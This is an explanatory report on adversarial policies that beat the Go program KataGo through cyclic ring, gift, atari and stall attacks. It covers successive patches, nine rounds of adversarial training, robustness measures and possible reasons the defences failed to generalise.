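The network learned about rings gradually. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on a Go forum, Wu wrote that about 20 successive networks first learned the basic facts, such as that a ring can die and that the attacker should keep filling its liberties, and only then began to find the moves that come earlier in the attack. Another participant reported that the policy probability of the correct move in one position had risen from 2% to 7.8% within three networks. In the earlier example of KataGo's search formula, the same increase would make the search try the move after about 11 visits instead of 65.

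In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu wrote that most of the early improvement was in positions close to the final capture and that the network was "probably still quite exploitable". An attacker could make the capture unavoidable many moves in advance, before KataGo detected the danger.

By May 2023, the patched KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94%) against the original adversary without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. Before the patch, it had lost every game. With 32 visits of search, the patched version won all 50 games.

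Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against patched networks. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but built the ring near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

This extra training took 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a V100 graphics processor running for a day). Each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had against the unpatched program. Wang and colleagues therefore thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

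### Gifts and bigger rings

Tseng and colleagues tested two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Judging by the amount of training data, these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training that included ring positions, respectively, as the May 2023 network.

To look for a different kind of weakness, the researchers first trained an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, against the December 2023 network. At one point it learned to drag games out with long series of repeated captures, and 59% of its training games reached the 900-move limit. They stopped this by scoring such games as worse than any ordinary defeat. The adversary eventually discovered the *gift attack*.

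The attack begins with a group of the adversary's stones that should be dead. KataGo then plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier board position, which the *superko* rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to make its group permanently safe, and KataGo loses an area it should have kept.

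*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. A gift at move 344 saved one of the adversary's dead groups, and another at move 366 decided the game. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo's network receives the moves that superko forbids as input. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without that rule.

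Tseng and colleagues also found a new cyclic attack on the same network by training the May 2023 adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. The stones inside the attack's ring nearly always had the same shape. They suspect that Wu's training had left fewer shapes that worked against the network.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games), and the new cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

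Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, the adversary had learned to build a larger, oblong ring and was winning most of its games. Its results were still improving when training stopped.

The table shows the whole sequence. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the network.

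| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | Pass | No search | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
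| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues put the compute used to train the original cyclic adversary at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The figure here is 10% because Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training had taken more compute than previously thought.

At 4,096 visits, successive cyclic adversaries won 47%, 65% and 75% of their games, even though each new network had trained longer on ring positions. More training of the same kind was therefore not making KataGo impractical to exploit. The rising win rates don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the adversaries also differed in their training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary trained against the December network happened to settle on a narrow pattern that was hard to improve. At 65,536 visits,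 that adversary won 27% of its games against the December network, while the larger-ring adversary won 35% without having trained against it.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, learned all three new attacks from game records and tried them on the December network. The gift attack worked when KataGo didn't search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The cyclic attack with the fixed inner shape succeeded at 512 visits after more than 20 failures. The larger-ring attack worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. A skilled person could therefore still beat a patched network that played at a superhuman level.

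### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find the attacks first by training an agent and an adversary in alternation. They began with the unpatched June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The agent trained until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
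2. The researchers froze the agent and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached a compute limit.

The 18% was a compromise between robustness and ordinary strength. Games against the adversary supplied only about 10% of the training data, because KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play, which gives about twice as much data per game. In preliminary tests, raising that share of the data to 20% or more often made the agent much weaker at ordinary Go, while lowering it to 5% or less made the agent learn to defend itself more slowly.

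After nine rounds, the researchers played every adversary against every agent, and the side that had trained last tended to win. With at least 16 visits, each agent usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Each adversary could likewise usually beat its latest training opponent and all earlier agents, especially when they searched little.

The agents kept their defenses against old attacks because their training data still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries' training data didn't, but their newer attacks still worked on older agents.

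The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the agents they were trained to attack once those agents used 16 or more visits. It is more likely that these adversaries had become stuck during training than that the three agents were especially robust, because the ninth adversary beat all three agents even when they used many visits.

The table shows the compute for each round in GPU-days and how the new adversary changed its attack.

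| Round | Defence | Attack | Change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | A small, safe group inside the ring |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | A very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | A smaller ring, closer to the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | A small inner group at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | A larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Repeated captures of single stones in the inner group |
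| 8 | 32 | 308 | Little change |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | A small diamond inside the ring |

Defending against a known attack took little compute. All nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute used to train the original network, and the agents quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, or 18 times as much. The researchers think a better training schedule would have saved about 420 GPU-days in round 4, but attack would still have taken more than 16 times as much compute as defence.

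The compute needed to train adversaries limited how many attacks the agent could practise against. From round 6 onward, the researchers mostly gave each adversary a fixed amount of training, even though they weren't sure that practising against weak adversaries would help the agent.

The ninth adversary was trained for longer to test the final agent. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training compute was 26% of the agent's. Both totals include the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, because neither side could have been trained to this stage without them. The ninth round of attack alone used less than 4% of the agent's total.

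The defence also made the agent somewhat worse at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the unpatched June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games. The researchers estimated that the agent was still far stronger than any human.

### Attackers that skipped the nine rounds

A real attacker might have access only to the finished agent, not to the agents and adversaries from earlier rounds. To imitate this, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against the final agent.

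The first started from the same early adversary as the gift attack. It learned to surround a ring held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them. These links are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. When the adversary threatened to cut one of the links, the agent connected it. This used up the ring's liberties, and the adversary captured the whole group on the next move. The researchers called this the *atari attack* because the adversary left many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move.

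The second started from the original cyclic adversary. It passed on its first few moves, then built a fairly conventional ring. The researchers called this the *stall attack*.

| Attack on the final agent | Adversary's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | 9% | 91% | 5% |

The atari adversary won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary took longer to reach that level against the unpatched network, so nine rounds of defence had not made the agent harder to exploit when it did little search. But at 4,096 visits both new attacks almost always failed, and further training improved them little.

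The adversaries could win even when they searched less than the agent. They used 600 visits per move in these tests, slightly more than the agent's 512. With only 64 visits, the stall adversary won as often as before, and the atari adversary still won more than half its games. Both won some games without searching at all.

The failures at 4,096 visits don't prove that the agent was safe, because the ninth adversary from the main experiment won 59% of its games at that level. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly learned a method that worked against deep search. A longer run might or might not have produced a similar jump.

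Tseng and colleagues also tested whether attacks transferred between the two kinds of training. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not been trained against. The cyclic adversary trained against that network won only 5% against the final agent. Training directly against a series of adversaries seems to have protected against a wider range of ring attacks than training from hand-written positions. However, the comparison involves only one adversary in each direction, and the ninth adversary had received considerably more training.

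### Three measures of robustness

Go has no obvious equivalent of the perturbation budget used for falsified observations. An adversary can make any legal move, and a perfect opponent would beat every existing program. Tseng and colleagues therefore defined three other ways to measure robustness.

A program is not *human-robust* if a person of normal skill, choosing its moves whenever it is about to make a serious mistake, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The definition assumes an observer who knows exactly when those mistakes are coming and asks the person to step in, so the person doesn't need to know in advance where the program is weak.

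None of the defended networks passed this test. An amateur could stop most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not giving away two stones. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could do this almost every time.

*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a given rate, such as 50% of games, without using more compute per move than the agent. An experiment can give only an upper limit, because an attack that needs less training compute may exist. For a 50% win rate, the limit can't exceed the compute used to train the agent, since the same amount could train an equally strong player.

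The rule against passing raised the compute needed to beat KataGo at low search. The pass adversary had taken 20 GPU-days in total. With the rule in place, a new adversary needed 164 GPU-days of training to beat KataGo playing without search. For the other defences, the table shows the compute used to train the adversaries that won at least half their games at 4,096 visits.

| Network | Adversary's total compute | Share of the network's compute |
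|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | 2,223 GPU-days | 10% |
| December 2023 | 4,476 GPU-days | 13% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 GPU-days | 9% |
| Final agent after nine rounds | 7,337 GPU-days | 26% |

Wu's training on ring positions raised the compute known to be enough for an attack by 65% to 100%, but the compute used to train KataGo grew by a similar proportion, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. The nine rounds more than tripled the compute known to be enough for an attack. These totals assume that the attacker starts from scratch. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only another 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network.

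*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly an agent's results improve as it searches more. To compare attacks tested at different numbers of visits, we can convert win rates to Elo points and calculate how many points the adversary lost each time KataGo's visits doubled.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Elo points lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic, unpatched network | 4,096 → 10 million | 97% → 72% | 41 |
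| Cyclic, May 2023 network | 4,096 → 100,000 | 47% → 17.5% | 54 |
| Cyclic, December 2023 network | 4,096 → 65,536 | 65% → 27% | 70 |
| Cyclic, May 2024 network | 4,096 → 65,536 | 75% → 56% | 37 |
| Ninth adversary, final agent | 4,096 → 65,536 | 59% → 42% | 30 |
| Atari, final agent | 512 → 4,096 | 81% → 4% | 268 |
| Stall, final agent | 512 → 4,096 | 91% → 5% | 304 |

According to KataGo's training website, doubling KataGo's speed may be worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points in ordinary games between its networks. Extra search therefore helped against the atari and stall attacks at least as much as it does in ordinary play, but far less against the strongest cyclic attacks. The benefit of extra search may shrink as visits increase, which would make this comparison less reliable above 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues also measured how much each network gained from extra search against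 a copy of itself, and found that KataGo needed more search to overcome the strongest cyclic adversaries than to overcome its own copy.

The gift attack also failed quickly above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine's attempts to copy it suggest why. The attack works only if KataGo's search rates the gift highly enough to play but doesn't reach the consequences a few moves later. More search makes that balance harder to achieve. Cyclic attacks don't depend on it, because their traps can extend beyond the moves KataGo's search examines.

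### Networks released since May 2024

KataGo's networks have changed since these tests. The project's training website lists a larger design introduced in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test because their attack software would have needed changes to run it. The website also lists new, very strong networks released in March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse players' games, reports that KataGo has released networks based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

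No one appears to have published a test of any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 against an adversary newly trained to beat it. The project's ratings can't replace such a test, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in a July 2026 match. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was mainly a contest over territory, without a fierce fight in the middle, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). The match shows how well KataGo plays against a very strong opponent under a handicap, but it gives little information about whether a weak player could still beat the program by exploiting a blind spot.

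## Why did training on the attacks not teach KataGo the general lesson?

KataGo's networks learned to defend the rings of stones they had trained on but kept misjudging new ones, whereas a person who understands why one ring can die will usually recognise the danger in others. Researchers have blamed the design of the network, the rarity of rings in ordinary games, self-play itself and the small number of attacks used in training.

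### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go* how a network might misjudge rings. Roughly, it may learn to follow a group in every direction and add up the liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so this method counts the same liberties again on every lap.

Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the group surrounding it has 12. The two groups are in a *capturing race*, in which the group that runs out of liberties first dies, so the ring should lose. But counting around the ring twice gives 16 liberties, so the ring looks safe. According to Wu, a method that counts this way works for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that also handles rings.

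The usual way of judging *eyes*, the empty points enclosed by a group, can also fail for rings. A group with two real eyes is alive, but an eye is false if the opponent can break it by capturing some of the stones around it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a common shortcut that treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for the two-headed dragon, a ring whose two eyes look false but work as real ones. People also misjudge this shape at first, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it.

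KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses a ring, which fits the counting theory. But Wu calls the theory an oversimplification, and nobody has shown that the networks calculate this way. Researchers could test it with pairs of positions, one with a closed ring of stones and the other with an open chain, where both have the same liberties and face the same race. If the network overrates only the closed ring, the theory is probably right.

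### Would a transformer judge rings correctly?

Wu suspected that the mistake comes from convolution, a design that Go programs share with older image-recognition networks. In a convolutional layer, the result for each point depends only on nearby points in the previous layer, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo also summarizes the whole board within single layers, but such a summary may not show which stones connect to which.

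Each layer of a transformer can pass information directly between any two points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images. It had 16 layers and learned from self-play for 563 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same compute per move, but with 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best professionals.

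*Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the transformer won two of three games against professionals. It lost the first of two games against Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening. KataGo had needed special training positions to learn that opening, and the transformer had not trained on them. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, which the transformer won.

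The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against it, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the transformer captured the stones inside the ring at move 255, the defence an amateur would choose. But the adversary moved back into the empty space, built a new group there and captured the ring at move 335. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack.

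A network can therefore have the weakness without using convolution. But the transformer was trained with less than 3% of the compute used for the original KataGo network, and the adversary's extra training alone used 73% as much compute as the transformer's training. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

The transformer also learned from ordinary self-play, so its defeat doesn't show how well a transformer would learn from ring positions. To find out, researchers could train a transformer and a convolutional network to the same strength, give both the same ring positions, and then train a new adversary against each.

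### A mixed network and a weaker test

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues in Taiwan tried a compromise. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that has three transformer blocks spaced among seven convolutional ones. To save compute, the group trained both networks to imitate a million games by strong human players instead of using self-play.

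They then used 24 recorded games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo. From each game they took a position in which a ring had already appeared, and the adversary played it 30 times against each network. Over 720 games against each network, the attack succeeded in 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if all 30 games from a position ended the same way, leaving only 24 independent results, the margin of error on each percentage would be less than 20 points. But part of the gain may come from the mixed network being stronger in general, because it also won more games against a set of KataGo networks (60.9% compared with 53.6%).

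The mixed network was still far from reliable. Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own the stones in the ring, with 1 for black and −1 for white. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, which is still slightly worse than the error of 1 that a network would get if it always output 0, meaning undecided.

The test is also much easier than facing a new attacker, because the adversary had learned which rings fool KataGo and didn't train against the mixed network. An adversary trained against the mixed network would need to find only one kind of ring that the network still misjudges. Against the vision transformer, the same adversary went from winning 2.5% of games to 78% after training against it, even though the transformer was searching much more deeply by then. The result from Taiwan is therefore good evidence that transformer blocks help with familiar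 rings, but weak evidence that they make a program hard to exploit.

### Too many kinds of ring

Wu's fuller explanation is that rings are rare in self-play and vary in too many ways. They differ in

- the size of the ring
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none
- whether it is a two-headed dragon
- whether its stones connect solidly or loosely
- whether the group inside is alive, dead or unsettled
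- whether the ring is racing an outside group, making eyes or both
- whether there is a *ko*, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone
- whether the opponent must make preparatory moves before filling some of the liberties
- whether there is another ring inside.

If we distinguish only three sizes of ring, this list allows up to 2,592 combinations, though some can't occur. The number of liberties matters too. If three groups can each have between one and ten liberties, the number of combinations rises to about 2.6 million.

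Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Wu reports that after training on hand-made ring positions, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. The remaining mistakes are in unusual combinations. An adversary finds one of these more or less by chance and then keeps using it, so the ring it settles on is little evidence of how many others would work.

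KataGo also misjudges rare positions unrelated to rings. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Go collection from the early 1700s, contains a long string of stones that the opponent could capture at once but must not capture too early. Wu reports that networks trained for normal play are hopeless at it. He trained a network for a week on games that all started from this position, and it found promising moves that he had not seen in any earlier analysis. A network can therefore learn a rare structure with enough training on it, although this network trained on only one problem.

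The adversaries are further evidence that practice matters more than design. Their convolutional networks have only six blocks, compared with 40 in the original KataGo network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that such a shallow network can't take in the whole board at once and may be especially weak in large capturing races. Yet the adversaries, which practise ring fights constantly, handle their own kind of ring well enough to beat KataGo.

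A direct test would be to train several copies of a network on the same number of ring games, with 10 kinds of ring for one copy, 100 for another and 1,000 for a third. If the copies with more variety also did better on kinds they had never trained on, more varied data would probably fix much of the problem. If they improved only on the kinds they had trained on, the network would be learning rings one at a time. The test could use small boards to save compute, since the vision transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

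The gift attack needs a separate explanation because it depends on the superko rule against repeating a board position, which almost never affects which move is best. Similar shapes appear fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned from the harmless cases and did not learn the exception. Training it on pairs of positions that differ only in whether the rule applies would show whether it can learn the rule or only this shape.

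### Does self-play explore too little?

After the transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so they make the same mistakes. If both treat a ring as safe, neither attacks it, and its survival seems to confirm the judgement.

Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern. Suppose capturing a ring takes ten moves that look pointless, and the program tries each with a probability of 5%. The full sequence would appear about once in 10 trillion attempts, while KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games.

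But a network can acquire the weakness without self-play. The convolutional network in the Taiwanese experiment learned from human games and still lost to the attack 70% of the time. Human games rarely contain large rings either, so both results could come from a lack of examples. The comparison is imperfect because that network was small and may have lost some games through ordinary mistakes.

Self-play also doesn't fully explain why later training failed. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, the agent regularly faced an adversary that attacked rings, but it learned to stop only the known attacks.

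Researchers could measure the effect of self-play by training two programs from scratch with the same compute and network design. One would play only itself, and the other would also face opponents trained to exploit it. The researchers would then compare how much compute a new adversary needs to beat each one. If the two programs were about equally easy to beat, self-play would be an unlikely cause of their vulnerability.

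### Were nine attacks too few?

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many the agent could train against. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

If each defence also protected against similar attacks, finding new attacks should have taken more and more compute. The compute spent on attacks over the nine rounds shows no clear trend, but the researchers didn't train every adversary to the same win rate, so this evidence is inconclusive.

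A better test would be to save copies of the agent after 3, 9 and 27 rounds and train a new adversary against each copy until the adversary won half its games. If the compute needed to reach that win rate kept rising, it would be worth collecting more attacks. If it stayed flat, the agent would be fixing individual weaknesses without making the next one any harder to find.

On present evidence, the main reason is that KataGo saw too few varied examples. Self-play seldom produces rings, and the adversaries that could supply them take a lot of compute to train. The network's design may also affect how many examples it needs. None of this explains why people need so few examples, and Wu describes the underlying problem as still unsolved.

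### KataGo switches to transformers

KataGo now uses transformer networks. According to its training website, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the project began moving its self-play to them in late August. KataGo's highest-rated network is a transformer. The developers wrote in September that training problems had probably kept the transformers from reaching their full strength.

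The analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since it switched to the new networks. This is encouraging, but the company is describing its own product, and its report isn't a test against an adversary. Researchers could now train adversaries against a KataGo transformer and against one of KataGo's last convolutional networks. If both networks had trained on similar ring positions, this would come close to the missing comparison between the two designs.

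Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 series win over KataGo in July 2026 tested the program's ordinary strength, not how easily it could be exploited. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier with the cyclic attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

Shin's two-stone advantage put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about seven points on him during the game. Shin won by protecting his head start rather than by exploiting a blind spot, as Pelrine did.

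### Which remedies look promising?

The most direct remedy is to make attacks more varied and find them with less compute. Each of the nine rounds of attack took 568 GPU-days on average. At that rate, 100 attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024. A method that needed a tenth of the compute per attack would make 100 attacks feasible. Starting adversaries from different points also helps, since the gift attack and the atari attack both came from an early version of the original adversary.

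Examples could also come from a different version of the game. A participant in the forum discussion suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board join up, so groups form rings more often. This would produce many examples without an adversary, but nobody knows whether the lesson would carry over to a normal board.

*Latent adversarial training* could avoid the long search for moves that lead the network into a position it misjudges. The attacker slightly changes the numbers passing between the network's layers until its answer is wrong, and the network learns to give the right answer despite the change. Tseng and colleagues proposed this method but didn't test it. It may be particularly difficult to apply to Go, where a single stone can decide whether a group lives. A small internal change might therefore correspond to a position with a different right answer,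 and training would then teach the network to ignore a difference that matters.

They also suggest population and equilibrium methods such as PSRO and DeepNash, which might discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. The size of Go alone doesn't rule this out, since DeepNash plays Stratego, which has a vastly larger game tree. But each round of PSRO in Go would mean training another adversary, which already took the most compute in the nine-round experiment. DeepNash doesn't need separate adversaries, so it may be more practical.

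More search stops the gift attack but is a poor defense against the strongest cyclic attacks. If the ninth adversary kept losing about 30 Elo points with each doubling of visits, reducing its win rate from 42% at 65,536 visits to 5% would take about 15 more doublings, or over 2 billion visits per move. A single move would then take more than a week on a powerful home computer.

Finally, a program could keep learning while people use it, which would make it harder to study than a frozen one. The nine rounds suggest that a defender could keep up with attackers, since stopping a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. But the program would have to lose some games before it could learn from them, and an attacker might play misleading games to teach it bad habits. Continued learning also gives little protection to a program that anyone can download, because an attacker can train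 against a private copy and use the attack before the public version has adapted.
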